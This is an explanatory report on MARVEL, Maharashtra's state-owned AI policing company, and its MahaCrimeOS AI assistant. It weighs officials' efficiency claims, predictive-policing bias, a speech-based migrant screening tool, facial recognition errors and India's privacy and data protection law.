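# The debate over MARVEL and AI policing in Maharashtra

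## What is MARVEL, and what do officials say it achieves?

MARVEL, short for Maharashtra Research and Vigilance for Enhanced Law Enforcement Ltd, builds artificial intelligence tools for the police of Maharashtra, the western Indian state whose capital is Mumbai. It is a company owned by the state government. Its best-known product, MahaCrimeOS AI, is an assistant that reads complaints, proposes investigation steps and drafts the letters officers have to send. Officials say such tools let overloaded police work faster while officers still make the decisions. Digital rights groups, lawyers and journalists counter that police AI is spreading in Maharashtra and across India without a specific law, published tests or independent oversight. MARVEL is only one of several police bodies in the state that now build AI tools, so criticism of "police AI in Maharashtra" may not be about MARVEL.

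### The company

The state cabinet approved MARVEL in March 2024. Devendra Fadnavis, then home minister and now chief minister (the head of the state government), had led the push for it. According to Free Press Journal's *Maharashtra*, the cabinet set aside ₹23.33 crore (233.3 million rupees) for the project, and the state partnered with the Indian Institute of Management Nagpur, a business school, and Pinaka Technologies, a private firm. MARVEL was the smallest of three technology items on that day's agenda. The cabinet also allocated ₹75.89 crore to forensic workstations and servers for computer crime, and ₹41.66 crore to a forensic science centre.

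MARVEL became a registered company on 22 April 2024, according to a Government Resolution (a formal written order of the state) of 13 March 2026, the Government of Maharashtra's *AI Powered Investigation platform सॉफ्टवेअर व इतर अनुषंगिक बाबींकरिता प्रशासकीय मान्यता देणेबाबत* (2026). According to the order, MARVEL is a special purpose vehicle, a separate company with one defined task. Its office is on the business school's campus, and the police superintendent of Nagpur Rural, the district around the city of Nagpur, is automatically its chief executive. Harssh Poddar, who held the post in 2024 and 2025, has done most of the public explaining. The order puts the state's contribution at ₹4.2 crore a year for the first five years, or ₹21 crore in total, paid in as share capital. This is a little under the figure in the press, and the gap may only reflect costs outside the share capital.

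MARVEL is small by either figure. In 2024, when Poddar spoke to Mani in *How to Fight Crime With AI*, it had 25 technical experts and five projects, each for a different agency. Poddar insisted that MARVEL does not investigate anything. A police team describes what it needs, such as a tool for finding missing people, and MARVEL designs the tool and hands it over.

MARVEL's work has since expanded well beyond the police. On 1 April 2025 the cabinet widened its role to helping government offices in general adopt AI, according to ThePrint's *Maharashtra govt to set up panel on using AI in government offices*. A panel of senior officials called the Empowered Committee, under the Chief Secretary, the state's top civil servant, now decides which projects it takes on. By July 2025 sixteen state departments were using MARVEL's work, according to NITI Aayog's *‘MARVEL’ Brings AI-Powered Crime Prediction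 to Maharashtra’s Law Enforcement* (2025). The same entry credits MARVEL with identifying 5,600 cases of malnutrition in Sindhudurg district, with a system that recognises animal sounds and warns people living near forests, and with about 1,500 alerts to police, excise and transport officials during a state election. These are the submitter's own figures. NITI Aayog, the national government's policy think tank, publishes such entries as it receives them and expressly declines to endorse them.

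### How MahaCrimeOS AI works

The core of the system comes from CyberEye, a cybersecurity firm in Hyderabad. MARVEL and Microsoft's Indian development centre adapted it to the Maharashtra police's procedures and to Marathi, the state's main language. Officers in Nagpur Rural began using it in April 2025, at first under the name Crime-OS.

*A race against time*, a feature by Lim that Microsoft published in December 2025, centres on Nitu Y, a bank clerk in Nagpur district who put more than 3 million rupees into a fake share-trading app in March and April 2025. The app showed her profits of 9 million rupees, but the people behind it kept asking for more commission before she could withdraw anything. She grew suspicious and called the national cybercrime helpline.

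Nitu first filed a complaint, giving the police the site's address and social media account, phone numbers, screenshots of messages and bank statements. The software accepts PDFs, images, audio and handwritten notes in English, Hindi or Marathi, and sorts the facts it finds into the sections of a case file. It took 15 minutes to register her complaint as a First Information Report (FIR), the document that opens a criminal case in India.

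Next, a language model running on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service analyses the case and suggests what to do and in what order. Microsoft connects the model to India's criminal laws through retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up relevant passages and passes them to the model along with the question. This lets the model work from the wording of the law instead of what it absorbed in training, although the software can still retrieve the wrong passage and the model can still misread one.

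In a fraud case, the officer then has to ask banks to freeze accounts and hand over records, telecom companies to supply call records or block a number, and social media firms to take down an account. The software drafts these letters and the officer sends them.

The last step begins when the replies arrive. In *AI joins the Force For smarter probe, Maha Police deploy ‘Crime-OS’* (Fartode, 2025), Deepak Agrawal, a senior officer, says the tool goes through the bank's transactions, picks out suspicious ones and gives the investigator a summary. It can do something similar with call records, and can search public sources for a phone number. The investigator can ask it how to proceed or click on one of its suggestions.

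A person can therefore step in at each stage, but none of the officials' accounts gives the number of drafts or suggestions that officers correct or reject.

Vision IAS's *Satya Nadella launches AI-powered tool for Maharashtra police* (2025), an exam-coaching firm's digest of a newspaper report, lists narcotics and crimes against women as uses besides fraud, with other categories to follow. Microsoft briefly mentions in *Safeguarding Society with Visionary AI Leadership* that the system "profiles persons of interest", but does not explain what such a profile contains. Profiling a person involves more judgement than the clerical work of drafting a letter to a bank, but officials say far more about the letters.

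### Does MARVEL forecast crime?

All the uses described above start from a reported crime, whereas predictive policing uses past data to forecast where crime will happen, or who will commit or suffer it. An officer can check a list of suspicious transfers against the bank's records, but has no such record for checking software's rating of a street or person as risky. Police who act on that rating may also change what gets recorded about the street or person.

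MARVEL's mandate covers both crime prediction and investigation. NITI Aayog's entry lists prediction first and includes it in the title. Sujata Saunik, who was Chief Secretary in 2024, told Mani that the tools would provide "predictive modelling solutions" for officials to interpret. In the NITI Aayog entry, Poddar describes prediction in the present tense: "We design predictive models that highlight trends".

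That last remark is the best evidence that a forecasting tool exists, and it is thin. Nobody names the tool, the district that uses it or anything it has predicted. The inventory of MARVEL's products that Fartode gave in May 2025 is much more concrete, and every item on it is for detection or analysis:

- face matching in video, including in real time, for suspects and missing people
- a detector for more than 600 kinds of object, which alerts police when someone in a video carries a weapon
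- software that reads number plates and documents
- a chatbot that sorts call records, internet records and "tower dumps", the lists of phones that connected to a given mobile mast

Nagpur Rural's police also use computerised crime maps, according to Nagpur Today (2026). These maps record past crimes and could be used to build forecasts, but they are not forecasts themselves. The public evidence shows MARVEL helping with investigations, while prediction remains an ambition. A forecasting tool could be in use without publicity, but for now, critics who object to MARVEL as a predictive policing system are objecting to its mandate rather than to a documented use.

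### The results officials report

The most striking numbers come from one officer, Assistant Police Inspector Ashish Singh Thakur, who handled Nitu's case. The money in that case had passed through 40 to 50 banks. He told Lim that gathering the information for such a case used to take two to three months, because he had to write to each bank, take statements and trace the phone numbers by hand. This time it took about a week. He also said he can now handle seven or eight cases a month, up from one.

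There is no reason to think Thakur is making this up, and a speedup is plausible because writing forty near-identical letters takes time. But these are one officer's recollections, in a feature published by a company that sells the underlying service. The week also includes the time the banks and phone companies took to answer, which the software does not control. A bank may answer faster because the letter is complete and in the right form, or because the national system for reporting cyber fraud has improved.

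The usage figures suggest that Thakur may not be typical. Vision IAS reports 261 cases between April and mid-December 2025, and Nagpur Today reported "more than 260" a few weeks later, with 127 trained officers. That averages between one and two cases a month for each of the 23 police stations over about eight months. If Thakur handled seven or eight a month from the start, he alone would account for nearly a quarter of the total. Either most of the trained officers rarely used the tool, or the count covers something narrower than the cases Thakur had in mind.

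Lim also spoke to Sangita Gawande, an investigator who saw two or three cybercrime cases a month when she started seven years earlier and has seen about 200 a month for the past two years. That growth began before the tool arrived, so it reflects the scale of the problem rather than the tool's effect. Gawande credits the software with helping her finish reports sooner and giving her time to look at each case.

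By the time of the feature, the police had recovered about 800,000 rupees of Nitu's money from frozen accounts, roughly a quarter of what she lost. She was grateful for the support. A comparison would show whether a quarter is more than victims recovered before April 2025, or more than they recover in a neighbouring district.

The other showpiece is a hit-and-run, which Poddar recounted in Indian Masterminds' *India’s First AI Policing Model*. A truck had killed a woman in Nagpur Rural, and a video of her husband carrying her body on his motorcycle had spread widely. The police knew only that the truck had some red markings. They took footage from toll plazas and ran two algorithms on it, one to pick out trucks with similar markings and the other to look for anomalies of speed and distance. Poddar had told Mani the year before the launch of MahaCrimeOS AI that software can use toll footage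 to calculate which vehicles would have been passing the scene at the time of the accident. The two algorithms narrowed the search to three trucks. Police seized one of them in the northern state of Uttar Pradesh, and "the accused was brought to book".

This is a better example than the fraud case in one respect, because police could check three trucks by ordinary means, so a wrong match need not have harmed anyone. But Poddar does not say how many trucks were in the footage, what evidence singled out the last one, or whether a court has convicted the driver. One success is also not enough to establish how often the same filters exclude the right vehicle. Indian Masterminds adds that traditional policing alone might never have solved the case. That is possible, but officers can also watch toll footage themselves, though much more slowly.

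None of these accounts compares results with similar cases or districts that lacked the software, or gives an error rate for what the software extracts, drafts or flags. Later praise for the district does not provide this evidence either. The Hitavada's *Nagpur Rural Police among State’s Best in cyber crime crackdown* reported that the force was recognized at a July 2026 meeting led by the state's police chief, and that it had brought 31 cases against people whose bank accounts fraudsters used to receive money. The force did that work under the guidance of Maharashtra Cyber, the state's cybercrime agency. MahaCrimeOS AI may have helped, but so may many other factors.

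### The officials' defence

Even if the efficiency figures were inflated, officials would still have a serious argument for MARVEL, starting with the size of the problem. Indians reported nearly 2.27 million cybercrime cases in 2024 and lost more than 228 billion rupees, according to national data that Lim cites. Microsoft's press release for the launch, *Maharashtra leads India's AI-powered cybercrime fight* (2025), gives a figure of over 3.6 million incidents for the same year, from the national reporting portal. The two counts presumably measure different things, but both are far more than investigators can handle with hand-typed letters. Lim writes that most of these investigators are not well versed in technology. Poddar says some of them "almost froze" when they were given a cybercrime case and waited for a senior colleague to tell them what to do.

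Ram Ganesh, the founder of CyberEye, says officers used different terms for the same kind of fraud and had no standard form for requesting information from banks. That made it hard to notice when two cases involved the same gang. A system that makes everyone describe a fraud the same way could help even if its AI were mediocre.

Poddar claims that MARVEL makes investigations faster, helps them meet the standard set by the state police, and lets officers explain to a victim what they are doing. Saunik, in the NITI Aayog entry, adds higher conviction rates and more time for fieldwork. Poddar says MARVEL is there to "augment—not replace—human policing", and Saunik describes its role in almost the same words. Poddar expects AI to take over routine tasks while people supervise and correct it. Fadnavis calls "ethical and responsible AI for public good" the government's motto. In November 2026 he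 also warned that technology must not make the police complacent, as Mid-Day's *From smart tablets to forensic vans, Mumbai Police get a tech upgrade* (2026) reported.

On ethics, Poddar concedes that India has no specific law on AI, and says that academics at the Indian Institute of Management Nagpur assess MARVEL's tools before the police get them. This is more than many police forces can offer, but the institute is one of MARVEL's founding partners and its director sits on the company's board, so the assessment is not fully independent.

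He defends state ownership because, he says, private companies' tools put sensitive government data at risk, and without it separate departments end up with tools that cannot exchange information. The first reason is hard to reconcile with MahaCrimeOS AI, which uses a private firm's engine and runs on Microsoft's cloud. It fits better with software that MARVEL's own staff write.

### Where things stood in late 2026

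Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, presented MahaCrimeOS AI in Mumbai on 12 December 2025. Much of the coverage, such as Outlook Business' *Maharashtra Rolls Out Microsoft-Powered MahaCrimeOS AI to All 1,100 Police Stations*, gave the impression that the whole state was about to have it. Microsoft was more careful in its press release, stating that the tool was live in 23 stations and that Fadnavis had "proposed" extending it to 1,100. Elsewhere, Microsoft gives 25 pilot stations, including the district's cyber crime station, which may explain part of the difference.

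State records describe an even more cautious plan. Two days before Nadella's appearance, the Empowered Committee approved a ₹2 crore pilot in Nagpur Rural and required the results to be reported back to it before any statewide expansion. A March 2026 resolution put that decision into effect. The resolution refers only to an "AI Powered Investigation platform", but the company, district and purpose all match MahaCrimeOS AI. No public record since then shows the tool in regular use outside Nagpur Rural. Published figures suggest that it was still in use at only 23 or 25 stations in late 2026.

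Other parts of the police have been building their own systems. In Beed district, the local force developed DeepEye AI, which does much of what MahaCrimeOS AI does and also handles charge sheets, CCTV analysis and the tracking of trials. The Beed police trained it on all the district's FIRs since 2017 and on more than 800 charge sheets. They say it drafts an FIR in three to four minutes, down from three to four hours. Citing a police press release, Gajbhiye (2026) reports in *DeepEye AI* that a panel of three outside experts, two from public research institutes and one from an AI company, spent a day in July 2026 going through 65 test cases and was satisfied. That is more outside testing than anyone has reported for MahaCrimeOS AI, but the police did not release the number of cases the software got right.

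On 21 November 2026 Fadnavis announced a third system of this type, "Tapas Sarathi" (roughly, "investigation guide"), which is meant to manage a case and its evidence from the FIR to the charge sheet. It is still in development, according to Prokerala's *Maha CM Fadnavis inaugurates high-tech facilities for Brihanmumbai Police Commissionerate* (2026), and the announcement did not name its developer. At the same event he launched "Pratyancha", which Akila News' *મુંબઈ પોલીસમાં ટેકનોલોજી ક્રાંતિ* (2026) describes as a Mumbai Police fusion centre (a centre that combines intelligence from separate sources). MARVEL was not one of the four technology partners he gave mementos to at the event.

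Of these four, only MahaCrimeOS AI is demonstrably MARVEL's, and MARVEL shares credit for it with CyberEye and Microsoft. DeepEye AI belongs to the Beed police and Pratyancha to the Mumbai police. Tapas Sarathi may also involve MARVEL. If it does not, Maharashtra will have three separate assistants for taking a case forward from the FIR, the kind of fragmentation Poddar says the state created MARVEL to prevent.

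## Could police AI in Maharashtra cast suspicion on the wrong people?

It could, but the risk varies greatly by tool, and the harshest criticism concerns tools that MARVEL did not build. Skewed police records can distort a crime forecast. A speech test the state plans for migrants could easily flag more citizens than foreigners. With MARVEL's documented tools, the more likely problem is that an overworked officer accepts a wrong draft or face match.

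### How police records can mislead a forecast

An FIR exists only if somebody complains and an officer agrees to write the complaint down. According to *Tracing The Rise of Predictive Policing in India*, an article from the digital rights group SFLC.in, crimes against women, caste violence and offences by powerful people often go unrecorded, while communities that police already watch closely are overrepresented in the records. A model trained on FIRs will rate those communities' streets as high-risk. Police go there more often, see more offences and write more FIRs, and the next version of the model learns from those.

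*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes the same loop in a neighbourhood with many immigrants and an average level of crime. Extra police attention raises the number of recorded crimes, which brings still more police.

The size of this effect depends on how police use the forecast. Suppose two neighbourhoods have equal crime, but one starts with twice the patrols and therefore twice the recorded crime. If police divide patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the imbalance stays at two to one indefinitely, because nothing in the data corrects it. If they send every spare patrol to the neighbourhood the forecast ranks highest, the imbalance grows with each round.

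In 2016, Lum and Isaac simulated a predictive policing model on drug crime in Oakland, California. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) recounts that police following the model would have kept going to minority and low-income neighbourhoods. Police can weaken the feedback loop between patrols and predictions by training models only on crimes that the public reports. Some skew remains because people report crime less in some places than in others. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists this problem among the risks of hotspot mapping.

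Forecasts could lead to detentions as well as extra patrols. Indian police can detain people to prevent an offence, and SPRF's *AI Policing and Surveillance in India*, a think-tank commentary, warns that forecasts could indirectly justify such detentions when there is no specific offence.

The loop can arise only when police use software to decide where, or at whom, to look next. SFLC.in warns against confusing such software with tools that help after a crime, which include nearly all of MARVEL's documented tools. Drafting a letter to a bank or sorting call records does not send more officers to a neighbourhood. Reading number plates does not either, unless police use the accumulated sightings to decide which vehicles look suspicious, which SFLC.in counts as prediction. The forecasting models in MARVEL's mandate would be fully exposed to the loop if police began using them.

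Face matching is harder to classify. The software can only match a face to photographs it holds, so if a district loads it with police photographs, only people the police have arrested before risk a false match. The profiles of "persons of interest" that Microsoft mentions carry a similar risk if they draw on old police files. In an essay for the AI Now Institute, a research group, Bej and co-authors write that Indian police records often label people habitual criminals solely because of colonial ideas about caste. In their accounts of MARVEL's tools, officials don't say which photographs and records the tools use.

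### What fieldwork in Delhi found

The most detailed Indian evidence about such records is several years old and comes from Delhi. In 2015 the Delhi police and an institute of the national space agency began developing the Crime Mapping, Analytics and Predictive System (CMAPS). In January 2020 Vidushi Marda of the rights group ARTICLE 19 and doctoral student Shivangi Narayan presented *Data in New Delhi's Predictive Policing System*, a study of the data behind CMAPS.

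Marda told Analytics India Magazine that she and Narayan had hoped to examine datasets, models and outcomes (*In Conversation With Vidushi Marda, Senior Programme Officer at ARTICLE-19*). After some time inside the police, they decided they had to start earlier, with how officers create the data. Narayan talked to police who worked with the crime maps and to call-takers on the emergency number, 100.

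The call-takers decide what kind of crime a call is about. In The Polis Project's *Predictive policing and the construction of the criminal*, Narayan recounts that some told her "posh areas" do not call, and that the poor, who do, are always fighting with each other. They took calls from poorer areas less seriously. Whether they believed a woman could depend on her clothes or on whether she had been out with a male friend. The location database handled temporary settlements poorly because they lack standard addresses, so crimes there could easily be mapped to the wrong place.

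Marda and Narayan sorted these faults into historical bias (old prejudices that survive in the records), representational bias (groups that appear too often or too rarely) and measurement bias (records that are a poor stand-in for crime). These faults can skew the records in opposite directions. A slum will look safer than it is if a call-taker dismisses a fight there, and more dangerous than it is if residents call the police about everything. A model could send too many officers after one kind of crime and too few after another.

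One of Narayan's conversations bears on the officials' reply that people, not software, interpret the output. A Delhi policeman told her that illegal immigrants and "Muslim areas" were responsible for the city's crime. She pointed out that those areas looked free of crime on his own maps for the previous days. He answered that the residents went out to rob richer districts and did not want police attention at home. The policeman interpreted the maps himself and kept a prejudice that they contradicted.

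Marda and Narayan studied the manual hotspot mapping that CMAPS was to build on. They did not test forecasts or measure how far the maps differed from actual crime. Marda concludes that police should abandon predictive policing instead of trying to fix it. The fieldwork alone does not support that conclusion, though she also draws on research from other countries. Similar fieldwork in Nagpur Rural would be needed to find out whether that district's crime maps have the same faults.

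### The speech test for migrants

The state is also developing a tool to pick out undocumented Bangladeshi migrants and Rohingya refugees, a persecuted people from Myanmar, by their speech. Gupta (2026), in *Maharashtra, IIT Bombay Plans AI-Based Language Tool To Flag Suspected Bangladeshi Nationals*, relays the official account from the Hindustan Times. The state's information technology department is building the tool with the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay for ₹3 crore. It will analyse accent, tone and vocabulary in what an official called "an initial screening process", after which police would check nationality through documents.

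On 11 January 2026, at a manifesto launch for Mumbai's city elections, Fadnavis said the tool was around 60 per cent reliable after three months of testing. He expected it to reach 100 per cent in another five to six months and promised not to deploy it before then, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Tool to Track, Deport 100% Illegal Bangladeshis in Mumbai*. In April, *Citizenship at the Altar of Algorithms* (Iram and Hannan, 2026) still described the tool in the future tense. Fadnavis's deadline passed that summer, and there has been no public sign since April that police are using the tool.

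There is no sound basis for attributing the AI tool to detect Bangladeshis to MARVEL. Scroll's *Why experts say AI tool to detect Bangladeshis will be open to misuse* reports that the state's IT minister, Ashish Shelar, said the chief minister's office was handling the project. IIT Bombay and the department's secretary refused to answer questions. None of these accounts mentions MARVEL, although its wider mandate since 2025 would allow it to take part.

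No one has explained what the 60 per cent measures, either. Maitra (2026), in *India Is Using AI to Police Identity and Expel Minorities*, mistakenly calls it an error rate, but Fadnavis was describing how often the tool is right. The figure is still poor, since tossing a coin would score 50 per cent on a test with equal numbers of Indian and Bangladeshi speakers.

Avanti Deshpande and Jhanvi Anam, counsel at the digital rights group Internet Freedom Foundation, argue against the tool in The Quint article *Can an Algorithm Decide Who Belongs?*. They wrote in a personal capacity, and their article does not mention MARVEL.

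Their first objection is that dialects cross borders, so people from border areas are most likely to be mistaken for foreigners. The anthropologist Adil Hossain told Scroll that a person from Nadia district in the Indian state of West Bengal speaks like someone from Chuadanga, just across the border in Bangladesh. Many people in Assam's Barak Valley speak Sylheti, the dialect of a Bangladeshi district. Millions also moved to India after Partition in 1947 and the creation of Bangladesh in 1971, and kept their way of speaking. Babar Ali Mandal, who came to Mumbai from Nadia in 1997 and runs a footwear workshop, told Scroll he fears being wrongly deported.

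Deshpande and Anam also object that nobody outside the project knows what recordings the tool learns from, or how its developers decide that a dialect is "Indian" or "foreign". Arijit Mukherjee, an AI scientist, told Scroll that credible results would take thousands of audio clips from each region. Deshpande and Anam argue that one cannot treat the screening as a neutral technical step without knowing the data, because the screening determines whom police question.

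A person the tool misidentifies has no clear way to contest the result. Deshpande and Anam ask how much weight documents and witnesses would carry against it, and officials have not answered. No specific law governs the tool, and the national AI guidelines of November 2025 say India does not need a separate AI law for now.

Deshpande and Anam base their constitutional argument on Article 21, which protects the life and personal liberty of everyone in India, citizen or not. In *Selvi v State of Karnataka* (2010), a case about lie detectors and similar tests on suspects, the Supreme Court recognised a standard of "substantive due process", under which following a procedure is not enough if the procedure itself is unfair. Deshpande and Anam would prefer the state to keep AI out of citizenship questions altogether, but they say that if it does not, the tool must respect these rights. Iram and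 Hannan cite an older judgment, *Maneka Gandhi*, which requires any procedure affecting liberty to be fair, just and reasonable. They infer that people must be able to see and challenge the reasoning against them.

The principle that Deshpande and Anam take from *Selvi* covers all government action that tends to infringe personal liberty. Even if a screening itself decides nothing, as the state could argue, a flag that leads to questioning and possibly to a detention centre plausibly qualifies, though a court would still have to agree.

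### What a document check can repair

A fairly accurate tool can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose police screen 10,000 people, 200 of them undocumented, and the tool is right 90 per cent of the time for both groups. It would correctly flag 180 undocumented people and wrongly flag 980 others.

| Hypothetical group | Tool flags | Tool clears |
|---|---|---|
| 200 undocumented people | 180 | 20 |
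| 9,800 other people | 980 | 8,820 |

Suppose a tool screens 10,000 people, of whom 200 should be flagged, and judges 90 per cent of each group correctly. It would flag 1,160 people, about 84 per cent of them by mistake, because the people who should not be flagged far outnumber those who should. At 60 per cent accuracy, it would flag 120 people correctly and 3,920 wrongly, so 97 per cent of its flags would be mistakes. Even at 98 per cent accuracy, half of its flags would be mistakes.

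These shares depend on whom the police screen. If half of the 10,000 were undocumented, a tool with 90 per cent accuracy would be wrong about only one in ten of the people it flagged. Officials have not explained how police would choose whom to screen. If officers pick people who already seem suspicious to them, any prejudice in that choice comes before the software analyses anyone's speech.

The errors in the example are also spread evenly, but a real tool's errors would not be. Maitra concedes that human language experts make mistakes too, but says their mistakes vary from one expert to another, whereas software will misjudge the same dialect repeatedly. Maitra expects Bengali Muslims to suffer most, because their vocabulary is often closer to that of Bangladeshis. Hossain disagrees about the mechanism and says that accent follows geography, not religion. On either view, the software would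 flag some Indian citizens. Germany has used dialect software to check asylum claims since 2017, but Maitra says several EU countries and Turkey tested the technology and found it too immature to use.

A later document check would correct many of these errors. If all 980 people in the example had genuine papers to hand and an officer accepted them, the police would clear everyone, but only after a frightening afternoon. The check would not help someone whose papers are missing, and Maitra reports that police have often destroyed valid papers.

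Fadnavis says he wants the tool because many undocumented migrants carry Indian documents obtained by fraud in West Bengal, so papers cannot settle who is Indian. His deputy, Eknath Shinde, announced in February 2026 that the state would verify Aadhaar cards (the national identity card) and other papers, UNI reported. But papers are also the safeguard against the tool's mistakes. A citizen from Nadia whom the tool flagged would be showing West Bengal documents, which officials already distrust, and the flag would give the officer another reason to doubt those documents.

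Wrongful expulsions can happen without AI, as officials could fairly point out. In June 2025 Maharashtra police picked up four men from West Bengal who were living near Mumbai and pushed them into Bangladesh, Scroll reported, and the men were later brought back. A good enough tool might judge a person's speech better than an officer can. But the case also shows that human checks failed at this work before any software added to the suspicion. The pressure to find people has since grown. Five officers at every Mumbai police station are now assigned to identify undocumented Bangladeshis, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Maha Govt. Plans Statewide Crackdown On Bangladeshi Infiltration*.

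### When officers trust the output

MARVEL's own tools raise the same issue less dramatically. Bansal (2025) connected MahaCrimeOS AI with fair trials within days of its launch, in *What Maharashtra's AI policing rollout means for investigations, bias and fair trials*. Prasad (2025), a serving police officer who sees real value in the technology, raises the general worry in *AI In Policing*. Prasad writes that AI may not decide anything by itself, but it can shift who really influences a decision. Output that looks authoritative encourages automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine over one's own judgement. Responsibility can then spread among officers, managers and vendors.

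Errors in MahaCrimeOS AI would probably start at the complaint, because language models sometimes mistranslate or invent details. A single wrong digit may lead the police to ask a bank to freeze a stranger's account. A mistranslated sentence in an FIR could later make an honest complainant look as if she had changed her story. There is no public report of either happening in Maharashtra.

Officials reply that an officer reviews the draft. This works well for some errors, since comparing an account number with the original takes seconds. Review is less effective for a summary of suspicious transactions, because the officer would have to read the bank statements to know that the software has missed nothing. An investigator with 200 cases a month will not often do that reading, which the tool was supposed to save.

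Delhi shows how badly police AI can go wrong. Reporters from The Wire, an Indian news site, found that police there used facial recognition in more than 750 riot cases after communal violence in February 2020 (*As AI Took Over Policing in Delhi, Who Bore the Brunt?*, Pulitzer Center, 2025). The software compares a face from a video with a database and lists possible matches, each with a score. An officer then chooses one, so the decision was also made by a human in Delhi.

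Delhi police treat any match above 80 per cent similarity as positive and require corroborating evidence only for matches below that. The score measures how alike two images look to the software, not the chance that they show the same person. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union tested an Amazon system at the same 80 per cent setting, and it matched 28 members of the US Congress to people who had been arrested.

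One of the accused, whom The Wire calls Ali, spent more than four and a half years in jail before he got bail in a case about a policeman's killing. The investigating officer said police had used face recognition and image enhancement to identify everyone accused in that case. Ali's lawyer says the stone-thrower in the video wore a white jacket, while another camera showed Ali without a jacket and in a shirt of a different colour. An ordinary way to test such a match is an identification parade, in which a witness tries to pick the suspect out of a line of similar-looking people. The Wire reviewed court documents covering at least 50 accused and found that police had not held a parade for any of them.

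According to media reports, more than 80 per cent of the riot cases heard so far have ended in acquittal or discharge. Cases fail for many reasons, so this is not an error rate for the software. The cases were also outside Maharashtra, but the state's officials have not said what score counts as a match in MARVEL's own face-matching software, or what an officer must do before acting on a match.

An accused person cannot challenge a match without knowing there was one. Lawyers told The Wire that police have no legal duty to disclose it, and Ali's lawyer says the prosecution never explained its method. Disclosure matters much more for a face match than for a letter that MahaCrimeOS AI drafts to a bank, because the defence can contest the bank's reply directly. To contest a face match, the defence would want the score, the threshold and the other faces on the list.

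Prasad doubts that India needs a special law on police AI. He argues that as long as AI only assists, the presumption of innocence and the ordinary rules of criminal procedure already apply, and that a separate statute might imply that AI makes otherwise unlawful practices acceptable. In the Delhi cases, police could have held identification parades but did not, so they might ignore a new statute too. But the ordinary rules gave the accused no right to know about the match, and a new rule could give them that right.

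## What protects the personal data that police AI uses?

For now, the Constitution provides most of the protection for personal data that police AI uses. The main duties under India's general data protection law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 (DPDP Act), will not take effect until May 2027, and criminal investigations will then be exempt from nearly all of them. MARVEL must also follow a 2024 state order on how it obtains government data. The order covers security reasonably well but sets no limit on how long MARVEL may keep the data.

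### The constitutional test

In *K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2017), nine Supreme Court judges recognised privacy as part of the right to life and personal liberty under Article 21. A state body that intrudes on privacy must have a law authorising the intrusion (legality), a legitimate aim (necessity) and means rationally connected to that aim (proportionality). One judge added procedural guarantees against abuse as a fourth requirement.

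Two years later the Bombay High Court, whose jurisdiction covers Maharashtra, applied the four-part version in *Vinit Kumar v. Central Bureau of Investigation* (2019). A Mumbai businessman accused of paying a bank official a bribe of 1 million rupees had challenged three government orders to tap his phone. The Telegraph Act of 1885 allowed tapping only in a public emergency or in the interest of public safety. The government had invoked public safety, but the judges saw no danger to the public in the case. They quashed the orders and told the authorities to destroy the recordings.

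Marda (2020), in *From Protests to Chai, Facial Recognition is Creeping up on us*, concludes from this that the state cannot simply invoke security and must show that its action is proportionate. That is a fair reading, although the judges wrote little about proportionality because the orders had already failed on legality and aim. The lawyer Gautam Bhatia called the judgment a "textbook application of law and precedent" (Bhatia (2019), in *The Significance Of Bombay HC Ruling On Phone Tapping*).

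The case also shows that such protection can work slowly, since the ruling came ten years after the first order, which dated from October 2009. A review committee of senior officials was supposed to check each order. The Central Bureau of Investigation, the national agency running the case, first told the trial court that it had filed the committee's approvals, then told the High Court that it had never had any. The home ministry said it had shredded the orders.

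### Is a Government Resolution "law"?

In the phone-tapping case the judges could hold officials to a statute, but MARVEL has no statute of its own. The state set out MARVEL's role and its access to data in Government Resolutions, which departments issue without a vote in the legislature. If a resolution is not "law", any intrusion that rests on a resolution alone fails the first step of the test, however useful it is.

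Marda makes a similar argument about the national facial recognition system. The home ministry had told the Internet Freedom Foundation that the system's legal basis was a 2009 Cabinet note, and Marda replies that such a note is a procedural document, not law. A published resolution is more formal than a Cabinet note, but it still comes from the executive. In an older case, *Kharak Singh*, the Supreme Court also looked for a statutory basis, and it struck down night visits by police to a suspect's home because the police regulation behind them had none. *Puttaswamy* overruled *Kharak Singh* only where it denied a right to privacy.

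The state has two decent replies. The first is that policing is a state subject, and the Constitution lets a state government act on such subjects by executive order, without a statute. The *Puttaswamy* judges wrote of testing "legislation or executive action", so they did not assume that every intrusion would come from a legislature. The second is that officers do not need MARVEL's resolutions to investigate a crime, because criminal procedure law already lets them take statements and demand bank records, and the software only helps them read what they lawfully hold.

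The second reply works well for a letter to a bank but much less well for matching faces in live video. SFLC.in's *Artificial Intelligence and Surveillance in India* objects that general police powers were not written for continuous, automated or biometric surveillance. A power to look at CCTV footage after a robbery does not obviously include a power to have software check every passer-by. The first reply is also incomplete, because executive action must still pass the test, which first requires a law. A resolution alone is therefore probably too weak a basis for a serious intrusion, while ordinary investigation powers may be enough for work on a single case. No court is known to have ruled on this for MARVEL.

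Other police tools in Maharashtra may have even weaker authorization. A police officer developed Smart Prahari, which suggests patrol routes in Washim district based on patterns in FIRs. SFLC.in describes the tool as having no apparent formal approval.

A law can also limit a tool to its original purpose, but only if someone enforces it. In 2018 the Delhi High Court allowed the city's police to use facial recognition to trace missing children. According to SFLC.in, police later used it to screen crowds at rallies and protests. MARVEL's face-matching software already covers both missing people and suspects, so police can switch from one use to the other without changing its purpose.

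### What the data protection Act leaves in place

The DPDP Act places most of its duties on the "data fiduciary", the body that decides why and how to process personal data. A "data processor" handles data on the fiduciary's behalf. In a police AI project, the police would normally be the fiduciary and a software supplier the processor.

Section 17(1)(c) of *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (India Code, 2023) covers data processed "in the interest of prevention, detection, investigation or prosecution of any offence". The police can process such data without getting consent or giving notice. Under the Act, they don't have to make sure the data is accurate before using it in a decision, or erase it once it has served its purpose. The people concerned cannot use the Act to see or correct their records. The special protections for children's data do not apply, and neither does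 the central government's power to restrict transfers abroad.

Two duties still apply. Under section 8(1), the fiduciary remains responsible for its processors, so a police force could not escape liability by blaming a supplier for a leak. Section 8(5) requires reasonable security safeguards. But the duty to tell people about a breach, in section 8(6), does not apply. If a fraud victim's bank statements leaked, she could complain to the regulator, but the police would not have to tell her about the leak.

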